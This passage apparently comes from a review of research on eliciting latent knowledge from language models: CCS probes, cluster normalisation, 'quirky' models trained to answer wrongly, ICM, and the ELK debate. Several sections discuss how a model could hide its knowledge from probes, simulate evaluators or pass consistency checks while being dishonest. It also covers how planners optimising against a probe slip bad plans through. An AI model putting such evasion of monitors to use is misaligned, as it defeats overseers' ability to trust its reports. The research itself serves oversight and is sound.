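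Removing Alice's view does not fully explain the gain for CCS in the opinion experiment. On Mistral-7B, most of the original CCS probes scored near chance on sentiment, but only a few had tracked Alice's opinion. Clustering may also have removed other differences between the reviews, which would fit the smaller improvements it tended to produce on prompts without her opinion.

The method depends on each group containing a mixture of right answers. If nearly all "Banana" reviews were positive, subtracting the group's means would also remove most of the truth signal. Small groups carry the same risk. Laurito and colleagues allowed groups of only five pairs. If "positive" and "negative" are equally common, one in sixteen groups of that size will have the same right answer throughout, and normalisation will remove the truth signal from it completely.

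### Alice's implied opinion on smaller models

Laurito and colleagues could not test the repair on the version of the Alice experiment in which she is anti-capitalist, because ordinary CCS already worked there on all three models they tried. On Mistral-7B, PCA on differences classified every company correctly, and no CCS probe consistently gave Alice's answer. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes had done so.

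The models' outputs did follow Alice. When the examples showed her avoiding the word "company", accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. This is much closer to the intended effect of the 2022 misleading prefix, because output accuracy fell below 50% while the probes stayed accurate. It is good evidence for claim 2 and for the limited sense of claim 5, that a probe can recover information the output does not express.

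However, accuracy on other topics also fell, from 98% to 62% for Mistral-7B, so the examples partly confused the model. And because the model was predicting what Alice would say, giving her wrong answer was not a lie. Laurito and colleagues suspected that their result differed from the one for Chinchilla because Chinchilla is about ten times larger and represents Alice's view more prominently. If so, CCS may become less robust to simulated opinions as models improve.

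Cluster normalisation did not reduce sensitivity to templates. On CommonClaim, it changed average accuracy by at most one point with any of the three prompts, because the instructions were the same for every example and left no groups to separate. Laurito and colleagues also said that the method cannot distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a simulated character. A character's judgment of an answer reverses between the two halves of a pair, just as truth does, so it cancels when the halves are averaged and the clustering step cannot detect it.

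### Testing harmful and safe statements

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, an AAAI conference paper, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) extended CCS to measure whether a probe stays consistent between opposed statements, rather than to make it more accurate. They paired a harmful statement, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", with a safe one, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and appended "Yes" and "No" to both.

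A CCS probe gives the four texts the values $p_S^+$, $p_S^-$, $p_H^+$ and $p_H^-$, where S and H stand for safe and harmful. Agreeing with the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one. The Polar Consistency score measures departures from this:

$$PC = \pm\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_S^+ - p_H^-)^2 + (p_S^- - p_H^+)^2\right]$$

It is close to zero for a coherent probe, and negative if the probe prefers the safe statement with one answer word and the harmful statement with the other. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything also scores zero, so there is a second measure, the Contradiction Index:

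$$CI = p_S^+\,p_H^+ + p_S^-\,p_H^-$$

This score is high when the probe accepts or rejects both statements in a pair. The uninformative probe scores 0.5. A probe that gives 0.92 and 0.08 to the safe pair and 0.11 and 0.89 to the harmful pair scores 0.17.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied these measures to 16 models with up to nine billion parameters. One dataset formed opposites by inserting "not", which appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe could not succeed by detecting "not", as Levinstein and Herrmann's had. A control dataset replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". On the larger models, this replacement shifted average Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322. The two measures differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 between the "not" dataset and one that also included reworded opposites. The probes therefore responded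 to meaning and not merely to an extra word.

These measures compare related statements, which the CCS loss does not do, so they can identify some incoherent probes. But a probe that accepts every harmful statement and rejects every safe one gets the same score as a probe that does the opposite. A probe that tracks whether a statement is socially acceptable gets that score too. Low scores therefore show that the probe treats harmful and safe statements as opposites, but not that it has found what the model believes.

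### Which faults have a repair

Methods with exact solutions, such as VINC-S, remove the randomness of training. Cluster normalisation corrects much of the error caused by distractors that appear in both halves of a pair, at least on models of about seven billion parameters. A few trusted labels can determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", and compound sentences may do this without labels.

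None of these methods makes accuracy independent of the prompt or turns the outputs into reliable probabilities. They also do not help when one answer is right much more often than the other, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) still lists imbalanced training sets among the open problems. The human simulator problem has no repair either. Cluster normalisation can remove the effect of "Banana" because the word is the same in both halves of a pair, while truth reverses. Common belief also reverses, holds across paraphrases and follows the rules of "and" and "or", so none of these properties distinguishes it from truth.

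## Later label-free methods under similar tests

The failures of CCS could come from its particular loss or from the lack of labels. If the loss is the cause, methods with a different loss should avoid these failures. Researchers have compared CCS with other methods on models trained to give wrong answers, and on data with prominent distractors, unbalanced answers or questions that have no right answer.

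### Models trained to answer wrongly

The misleading prefix of 2022 may have confused the models instead of making them repeat falsehoods. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) set up a cleaner test by fine-tuning, or further training, eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Each was fine-tuned separately on 12 sets of yes-no questions. The resulting "quirky" model should answer correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, but follow a rule that is often wrong if "Bob" appears. In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78. He calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

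This design separates what a model outputs from what it can work out. The model mostly answers correctly for Alice, so it can work out the answer, and the researchers can check whether it still does so when it answers as Bob. A supervised probe trained on the right answers to Bob's prompts showed that it does, reaching an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's.

That probe learned from labelled examples of Bob's prompts, which nobody would have for a model whose errors are still unknown. Mallen and colleagues therefore trained other probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. For Alice, the right answer and the model's output coincide, so a probe could learn to follow either one, and only Bob's prompts reveal which. In a stricter version, they trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, because people can reliably check only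 easy answers. They scored each probe by how much of the gap between the two characters it recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{Alice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}$$

A probe that copies Bob scores 0%, and one that does as well as a supervised probe on Alice's prompts scores 100%. On the hard questions, 0% corresponded to a value of 0.53 and 100% to 0.87.

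| Gap recovered (%) | Trained on Alice, tested on Bob | Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones | Trained on all prompts, tested on Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81 | 68 | – |
| Difference of means | 76 | 69 | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73 | 60 | – |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89 | 75 | – |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85 | 72 | – |
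| CCS | 66 | 54 | 15 |
| PCA on differences | 66 | 54 | 36 |

The first five methods are supervised. For each probe, Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where it did nearly as well as at its best layer on the kind of question it was trained on. This was usually a middle layer. Probes from later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth.

CCS and PCA did worse than the supervised probes but much better than Bob. On Bob's hard questions, recovering 54% of the gap means an AUROC of about 0.71. These results support claim 5 in its limited sense, since the probes recovered correct answers that the models did not give.

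The label-free probes' performance on Alice's easy questions was also a good guide to their performance on Bob's hard ones. Training performance was a weaker guide for supervised probes, which could do very well on Alice's questions and then follow Bob's wrong answers.

### Why the distractors did not matter here

These results look much better than those with "Banana" and "Shed", mostly because the training data differed. The label-free probes in the first two columns were trained only on Alice's prompts. Every prompt had her name, so the name could not divide the questions into groups, and the model had no competing answer to represent as its output.

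That protection is absent in the last column, where the training data include both characters. The name now varies between questions but stays the same within each contrast pair, as the random words did. Bob's answer also becomes a feature that a probe can follow. CCS then recovers only 15% of the gap and PCA 36%, even though Mallen and colleagues used Alice's labels to choose the sign. The larger training set also contains harder questions, on which the truth may be less prominent, so the names may not account for the whole decline.

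Mallen and colleagues concluded that CCS and PCA gained nothing directly from being label-free, although a label-free method should benefit most from this kind of data because it can use questions that nobody can label. They valued these methods for their tendency to find a direction that does not depend on which character is answering.

Varying the wording reduced performance similarly. On Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues randomly gave each question one of ten or more differently styled templates. The share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 67% to −1% for CCS and from 59% to 6% for PCA, but only from 87% to 83% for logistic regression on the same contrast pairs. When the varied text was placed inside a fixed frame that ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, the share rose to 52% for CCS and 64% for PCA.

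Probes trained to predict Bob's answers in his own prompts also predicted them in Alice's prompts, where the model answered correctly. Bob's answers could therefore be predicted from the activations even when they did not determine the output. This is evidence that a model can represent several truth-like features at once, although here fine-tuning produced both.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when an answer was untrustworthy without working out the right one. They collected the outputs of probes from all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern of outputs was on each new question. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of about 0.94 using supervised probes and 0.90 using CCS probes. Detection was clearly weaker on three datasets where the model behaved much the same for both characters. Bob's name appears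 in all the datasets, so this suggests that the detector wasn't responding only to the name.

The main doubt about the design is that real models may not provide trustworthy examples like Alice's. Mallen and colleagues pointed out that a model might always compute something other than the truth that matches the truth wherever people can check. Training on checkable questions would then provide no examples of the model computing the truth separately. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a related problem in a game with a secret bit, where a probe's training data may not separate the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. Its remedy is to add labelled deceptive examples to the training data, but it acknowledges that someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught deceiving may have none.

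### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, Roger and Marks, proposed internal coherence maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM uses a pretrained model's own predictions, rather than a probe, to search for a good set of labels for many questions at once. Researchers can then fine-tune the model on those labels or put them in its prompt as worked examples.

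ICM gives each candidate set of labels $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when the model can confidently predict the label $y_i$ of question $x_i$ after reading the other questions with their labels. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both labeled "true". The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

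The search begins with eight randomly labelled examples. It then picks a question, gives it the label that is most likely according to the model, fixes any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels.

Mutual predictability excludes many solutions that the CCS loss allows. If coin tosses determine the labels for a thousand questions, the model can assign each label a probability of only about 0.5, for a total log probability of about −693. If the labels follow a rule that lets the model assign each one a probability of 0.9, the total is about −105. But any rule the model can readily pick up from examples gets a high score, whether it is about truth or about what a character in the prompt believes.

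ICM also chooses the sign without labelled examples. It uses the words "true" and "false", whose meaning the model has already learned, so reversing all the labels should make them harder to predict. When Wen and colleagues started the search on TruthfulQA with labels that were all wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. However, ICM relies on the model's outputs, which Burns excluded from CCS because they reflect what people would write.

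The table shows accuracy on new questions. The figures for CCS are upper estimates.

| Accuracy (%) | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer correct? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca: is the first response more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Blogs: which of two posts did a man write? | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

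The supplied labels are the correct ones, except on Alpaca, where they come from individual human annotators. ICM uses no labels but nearly matches the correct ones. The blog task resembles the situation ARC cared about, since human annotators reached only 60% and the model could do much better than the people who would normally supervise it.

In a larger experiment, Wen and colleagues used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses. They used these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

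Logical consistency again mattered less than the method's description suggests. Removing the consistency check lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. On Alpaca, without the check, the search almost always gave every pair the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but useless. Wen and colleagues attribute ICM's success mainly to mutual predictability and think logic mostly prevents such trivial solutions.

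The relative sizes of the score's two terms may explain why the score alone left many contradictions, which the search has to repair directly. With $\alpha$ at its usual starting value of 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score by 2, because the formula counts the pair in both orders. Increasing the probability of a single label from 0.50 to 0.52 raises the score by almost as much.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. They asked the model which of two poems was better, but defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. It can find a concept only if that concept is already prominent in the model's understanding of the task.

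### How much of ICM's success is special

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that procedures that use less compute perform nearly as well as ICM. One is to include worked examples with random labels in the prompt. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought accuracy to within one percentage point of the accuracy with correctly labelled examples. This suggests that the example helped mainly by showing the format of the task, since its random label contained no information.

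On GSM8K, accuracy reached only about 61% with randomly labeled examples, compared with about 68% with correctly labeled ones. Shrivastava and colleagues closed most of this gap by bootstrapping, in which the model labels some questions that then serve as worked examples in the next round. They also had the model label questions directly, corrected contradictions among the labels, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels. This worked almost as well as training on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

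They had trouble reproducing ICM itself with the released code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% during the search and then collapsed to about 46%. Someone without labels would not know when to stop the search. Other researchers had told them of similar problems.

Part of ICM's success on TruthfulQA may come from leaked labels. On that dataset, the consistency check requires two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their correct labels match, so the check itself uses the correct labels. For a question with five candidate answers, this reduces the possible labelings from 32 to two, and recognizing one obviously wrong answer determines the other four labels.

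Shrivastava and colleagues also tested a probe based on mutual predictability. It did about as well as CCS, and both were often close to a supervised probe. They attributed this to both methods looking for a direction that separates the examples by a wide margin.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theoretical explanation for why methods like ICM work. It treats coherence as regularisation, a preference for simple solutions that prevents overfitting. A set of answers counts as simple if the pretrained model can describe it briefly, and the paper argues that a pretrained model provides the best available measure of simplicity. If so, the measure should help wherever the truth is easy for the model to describe. It should help less against common misconceptions, which a model trained on human text may be able to describe just as briefly.

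### More realistic distractors

Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that the usual datasets were too easy to reveal such problems. Largely the same team then built harder datasets for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, published in February 2026. They tested two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained only to predict text.

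The label-free methods included CCS, PCA on differences and bootstrapped worked examples. The team used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it has similar accuracy and takes less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on easy labelled questions, in this case which of two numbers is larger, and applies it to harder ones. Two of their choices favour CCS. They took the probes from the layer at which CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K problems, and they chose the sign of the label-free probes by their test performance.

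In the first experiment, the 8-billion model had to decide which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem was correct. The researchers then gave one solution, chosen at random, a feature unrelated to correctness:

- In the endorsement version, the prompt added that a professor had given an answer, which agreed with that solution. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
- Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops changed the accuracy of most methods by no more than 5 points.
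- Rewriting the solution in the past or future tense changed most by no more than 2 points.

Canavan and colleagues suspected that an endorsement is more prominent to the language model than punctuation or tense. This fits the simple model of CCS and PCA, in which a distractor matters only when its effect is large compared with the effect of truth. Cluster normalisation had helped CCS when the distractor was Alice's stated opinion, but it made no appreciable difference when the distractor was the professor's endorsement.

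The other distractors occurred naturally in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. When it asked about factual correctness, the answers from every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched the leaning labels better.

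The probe trained on number comparisons also followed political leaning, so this failure was not limited to label-free methods. A small model may also encode too little information about many of the statements to separate true ones from false ones, in which case leaning would be the stronger signal even if the method were sound.

A test on comments from a news site avoids that problem, because each comment contains everything needed to classify it. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Both here and on LIAR, most methods tracked the more prominent feature even though the prompt stated plainly what the researchers wanted to know.

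### Unbalanced training data

Real datasets seldom have equal numbers of each answer. In a search for malicious code, for example, most of the code will be harmless. Normalisation weakens the truth signal when the answers are unbalanced, and if every training example has the same right answer, it should remove the average effect of truth completely.

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. CCS and PCA did much worse with only correct solutions than with balanced data but, to the researchers' surprise, did as well or better with only wrong ones.

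One possible reason is that solutions can be more or less obviously wrong. Suppose the difference between the two halves of pair $i$ is $-s_i t$, where $t$ is the truth direction and $s_i$ says how clearly the model represents the error. Subtracting the mean leaves

$$-(s_i - \bar s)\,t$$

which still varies along $t$ unless all the errors are equally clear. PCA could therefore find the truth direction from wrong solutions alone. If the model represents correct solutions more uniformly, the same would not work for them. This would explain the asymmetry, but the experiment did not measure how clearly the model represented each error.

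The results were worse on a more realistic task. Each example was a sequence of ten commands, largely written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini while it either did an assigned job honestly or tried to download and run a dummy malware file. The researchers trained the methods on data that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe and tested whether the methods ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

When 99% or 100% of the training data were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, and the imbalance could not affect it because it never used those data. On the 8-billion-parameter model it scored 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

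*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that performance was low even with balanced data and attributes this to prominent features such as length. The test may even have been too easy in one respect, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A method could have used that difference in style to separate them, but most still did poorly.

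### Questions without a right answer

A useful method should express uncertainty about questions that are too difficult for the model or have no objective answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, which state what people or governments ought to do. They wanted confident scores for the maths and intermediate scores for the politics.

To measure this, they calculated how much the spread of the maths scores contributed to the total spread. Let $G$ be the scores on maths and $P$ those on politics, with means $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$:

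$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

The result is 100% if all the political claims get the same score, equal to the average for maths. It is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and it falls towards zero if the method gives maths and politics very different scores.

On the 70-billion-parameter model, some label-free and easy-to-hard methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on maths, but none reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the maths and political scores have the same mean, a relative confidence below 60% implies that the political scores spread at least 81% as widely as the maths scores. A person reading the scores would have had little sign that the political questions had no right answer.

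The methods failed for different reasons. The CCS probe separated maths questions from political ones, so it was detecting where each claim came from rather than whether it was true. Bootstrapping eventually classified every politically liberal claim as correct, because each round of labels made the next more uniform. The resulting pattern was very predictable but did not represent knowledge.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements on three benchmark datasets. They noted that correct labels for moral questions are hard to construct because people use different moral frameworks. Agreement with a benchmark can show that ICM recovers a familiar pattern of judgement, but a confident answer to a new moral question may still reflect only the most predictable opinion.

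### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. One was to train a single probe on a weighted sum of two losses, the CCS loss on the unlabelled hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on easy, labelled number comparisons. Training on the CCS loss should favour features that are prominent in the hard questions, while the easy labels should rule out those unrelated to truth.

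The other was an ensemble that combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which were either random or the leading directions from PCA. Even if the most prominent direction represents a distractor, another may represent truth, so the difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each probe.

Consensus weighting adds probes one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the ensemble on most questions. This needs no labels, but it reinforces whatever the probes have in common, which may be the distractor. The alternative weights each probe according to its AUROC on the number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5, so these easy labels can suppress a probe that tracks politics.

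Both ideas helped in only some tests. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided picking up political leaning on LIAR, but toxicity still dominated their results on the comments. Rescaling the probes so that each contributed equally worsened the results with the professor's endorsement. One ensemble of PCA probes weighted by easy labels also ranked maths solutions poorly when the data included political claims. No method did reliably well on all three problems.

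Easy labels also don't solve the human simulator problem, because people rarely hold false beliefs about which of two numbers is larger. To exclude a probe that tracks common belief, researchers would have to include labelled questions that many people get wrong but to which the researchers know the correct answers.

Canavan and colleagues left some important methods out of their comparison. They did not test any that fine-tune the model, so the results do not apply directly to ICM followed by fine-tuning. They also did not test weak-to-strong generalization, which trains a capable model on labels from a less capable one. In all the methods they tested, the model had to give a verdict immediately, without reasoning in writing first. The two Llama models date from 2024, and more capable models may represent truth, or both truth and other people's views, more prominently.

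Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their data are artificial, especially the mixture of maths and politics, whose examples were easy to separate by source. They suggest rebalancing the training data with rough labels from a weak classifier, though distractors could mislead that classifier too. They did not test more sophisticated consistency conditions or models that deliberately interfere with attempts to elicit their knowledge, and left both for later work.

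## How research on eliciting latent knowledge adjusted

In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues published a forum post about what their experiments meant for alignment research. They had hoped to use CCS to detect deception by comparing the knowledge it extracted from a model with the claims in the model's output. After spending a lot of time on this, they thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly help anyone carry out an alignment strategy. They thought it 70% likely that the same was true of label-free methods based on consistency in general.

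These figures are informed opinions from a poll of five of the paper's six authors. The authors also returned to the view of ELK they had held before CCS appeared, that a full solution was between very difficult and nearly impossible and that partial solutions were hard but possible.

In the post, they treat CCS as one of a family of methods. To build such a method, a researcher chooses a property that the model's knowledge should have, expresses it as a formula, and searches the activations for a feature that fits the formula. For CCS, the property is consistency under negation and the formula is the loss. Theorems 1 and 2 show that this formula is too weak, but someone could write a stronger one. The main reason they give for doubting the whole family is therefore that many features other than the model's own knowledge also have the property.

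### Few candidates or many

Burns had expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and check. Farquhar and colleagues expect a capable model to represent many, because it should be able to simulate other agents and would probably store their knowledge in much the same form as its own. Each simulated agent's beliefs would then be about as consistent as the model's own. The model would also have room for many such features, because language models can store more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions (superposition).

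Some of these features might appear only with particular prompts. A given prompt might not bring out the feature that represents the model's own knowledge, and then even someone who checked every candidate would miss it.

Burns had proposed to separate human opinion from the model's belief by asking questions too hard for any person, on which the feature for human opinion should stay near fifty-fifty. This works only if people realise that they don't know the answer. A reader of his post pointed out that people can be confident and wrong when they think they have all the relevant information. In ARC's vault example, someone watching convincing fake footage would feel sure that the diamond was safe.

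Farquhar and colleagues add that the simulated agents need not be human. A misaligned superintelligent system would probably have a good model of an aligned one. It might also simulate a version of itself that is wrong about one proposition but otherwise almost identical, since working out the consequences of being mistaken is a useful way to reason. If researchers ask about that proposition, the simulated version's wrong answer could look as confident and consistent as the system's own right answer. This is a problem even for researchers who only want true predictions and don't care whose knowledge they come from.

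Another reader of Burns's post used a toy model to show how many candidates there could be. Suppose a model has $d$ dimensions and uses each for one fact. A statement of fact $i$ has the value 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and its negation has −1 in that position. Any direction $w$ whose entries are all 1 or −1 gives the statement a score of $w_i$ and the negation a score of $-w_i$, so the two scores are always opposite and equally strong. There are $2^d$ such directions, which is eight for three facts and more than a million for twenty, but only one of them gives the right answer for every fact.

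The reader thought this encoding unlikely, but expected real models to store groups of related claims, such as those that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. If truth became useful late in training, a model could then combine existing groups instead of building a new feature. Ten groups would allow 1,024 combinations, the number of candidates Burns was willing to accept, but a hundred groups would allow $2^{100}$.

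A search for consistent directions cannot distinguish a combination that the model uses from one that the probe has put together, so it could not narrow the candidates even if the model itself uses few of them, as Burns could argue. The main obstacle is that a label settles only the group it belongs to, so labels on questions about history would not help with a group of claims that nobody can check. The number of candidates matters less, because a hundred labelled questions, one from each group, would provide the hundred bits needed to choose the right combination.

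The same reader suggested a way to avoid choosing. Let $c(p)$ measure how consistent a predictor $p$ is, and let $x_0$ be an obviously harmless plan. The alarm for a new plan $x$ is

$$\text{alarm}(x) = \max_{p\,:\;p(x)\,\neq\,p(x_0)} c(p)$$

A new plan raises the alarm if any consistent predictor puts it on the opposite side from the harmless one. If the model's own judgment is among the predictors, a plan that the model recognises as bad will always raise the alarm, and nobody has to know which predictor triggered it. However, a plan that only a simulated person would condemn causes a false alarm. If a model simulates as many agents as Farquhar and colleagues expect, almost every plan could have some critic. By Theorem 1, a predictor with zero CCS loss exists for every possible verdict, so the search would also need a limit, such as considering only prominent features. The reader accepted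 this and noted that the limit must not exclude the truth.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have conceptual reasons for expecting many candidates but no solid empirical evidence. They also find it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it attributes to others. A method would then have to look for a property that marks knowledge as the model's own, but they tried to think of one and failed.

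In a footnote, they question whether a capable system's beliefs would be consistent. Calculating the exact probability of one statement can mean adding up the probabilities of every combination of the others, and fifty yes-no statements have about $10^{15}$ combinations. They suspect that a dangerously powerful system would be easier to build than one with mostly coherent probabilities. This matters more for elaborate consistency conditions than for negation, since a system can make the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 by calculating one from the other.

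They listed three findings that would substantially change their minds about these methods:

- evidence from a model's internal workings that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge
- a label-free loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to think it will identify the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features that a method has found

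The DeepMind researchers considered the last of these close to the center of their disagreement with Burns and colleagues. A probe that tracks a simulated person and one that tracks the model's own knowledge may both agree with human labels on most of a dataset, so accuracy cannot show that either candidate list contains the right feature. Burns's plan assumes that the right feature is among the candidates. The DeepMind researchers disagreed among themselves about how tractable these problems are.

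### Worst case and average case

The two sides also had different standards of success. In the worst-case version of ELK, which Christiano and colleagues set out in 2021, a training strategy must make an AI system report what it knows no matter how training shapes its internals. They chose this standard because they feared that methods suited to human-level systems might fail soon after systems passed that level, leaving too little time to develop new ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

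In the average-case version, a method has to work on the models people actually build, and may rely on regularities those models happen to have. Burns deliberately took this approach.

ARC had already considered consistency checks for the worst case. If a camera is tampered with in two nearly identical situations, but a person could see the tampering in only one, a reporter that simulates human judgment would report tampering only in that one. The mismatch might expose the reporter. ARC objected that a bad reporter could learn to give answers that pass such checks.

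Whether a reporter learns to translate honestly or only to look consistent to people depends partly on how much work each takes. Honest translation has to handle the predictor's whole model of the world, so it takes more work as that model grows. Looking consistent mostly requires a model of people, which may stay the same size. If it does, cheating takes less work than honest translation once the predictor is complicated enough, though ARC did not consider this argument conclusive.

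The failure of CCS therefore did little to change expectations about the worst case, where Farquhar and colleagues had not expected consistency to be enough. They concluded that its early success was not evidence that such methods work in the average case, because the probes seemed to find whatever was most prominent. They also expected simulated agents to cause trouble in ordinary use too.

Average accuracy can also be misleading if a system searches for answers that satisfy the probe. If a reporter wrongly approves one bad plan in a thousand and the planner considers a million bad plans, about a thousand will pass, and the planner may choose one of those because it looks best. A reader of Burns's post similarly worried that a method that depends on incidental features of current models may fail once developers optimise against it. Such a method could still serve as a check that nobody trains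 against.

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned part of the worst-case problem into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent an AI system and its surroundings as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. In their main example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers see the same measurements but not whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the system can make a good guess about it. But the reward the developers give the system cannot depend directly on sunshine, because they never observe it.

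Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable if it earns the highest expected reward under every possible change to its surroundings. They show that if a training strategy does not favor one robustly capable system over another, it may produce a system that simulates the evaluation procedure instead of an honest system, even if every evaluation during training is correct. Intuitively, a system that always gives the answer its evaluators will mark as right earns full reward everywhere, including where the evaluators are wrong.

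The theorem shows that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is *certain* to produce an honest system. It doesn't establish how likely a dishonest one is, and Friedl and colleagues also show that correct feedback can reward honesty in some circumstances. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use a model's activations to choose between equally capable systems. It is therefore a reason to keep studying models' internals, but not evidence that searching for consistency will find latent knowledge there.

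### Who checked the method, and when

Most of the published scrutiny took place on forums and in follow-up papers. Burns and colleagues posted their paper to a preprint server on 7 December 2022, and Huben criticized it on his blog the same month. The paper passed peer review and became a poster at ICLR 2023. Roger posted his replication in March 2023, and in May Emmons made his case about contrast pairs using only numbers from the original paper. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann followed in July. Farquhar and colleagues, at a company laboratory, submitted the theorems and distractor experiments on 15 December 2023, having discussed the work with Burns, Roger and Emmons. A forum curator who promoted their post wrote that he knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start research in this direction within the previous year or two.

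### Responses to the critiques

Some later work responds explicitly to the critics. Mallen and colleagues, who built the "quirky" models that answer wrongly for Bob, included random probes as a baseline and cited Roger's finding as the reason. They drew ten million random directions to see how well a probe could do by luck, and reasonably accurate ones were fairly common. Burns and colleagues had used the test labels to choose each probe's sign. Mallen and colleagues used the probe's training data instead, except when they trained label-free probes on all the prompts together. Laurito and colleagues also responded to the critics, designing their tests of cluster normalisation around the DeepMind distractors.

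In a July 2024 talk on the work of Farquhar and colleagues, Vikrant Varma, one of the DeepMind authors, suggested that researchers could go beyond consistency by using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for structural differences between truth and other features. This is a way to pursue the first of the three findings that would have changed the authors' minds.

They also added a note to their post saying that avoiding labels matters most in the worst case, and that supervised probes are probably feasible and a good place to start in many average-case situations. Their example was Azaria and Mitchell's method, which was in use before the DeepMind critique. The critique therefore did not start the work on supervised probes, though it may have encouraged it.

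A reader had made a related argument in a comment on Burns's original post in December 2022. If a model represents truth very simply, the reader argued, a supervised probe should find it too, so the important question is how simple the representation is, not whether the method uses labels. The reader thought label-free methods were mainly useful for checking answers obtained in other ways, and Burns basically agreed. Burns estimated a chance of about 75% to 80% that future models would represent truth in a suitably simple way, or could easily be made to.

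Supervised probes for dishonesty need examples in which researchers know that the model is being dishonest. The secret-bit game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* and Cooney's models trained to contradict their beliefs, both from 2026, provide such examples. These evaluations are more demanding tests of a probe than the 2022 experiments, which mostly measured agreement with the labels of familiar datasets.

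### Testbeds with known answers

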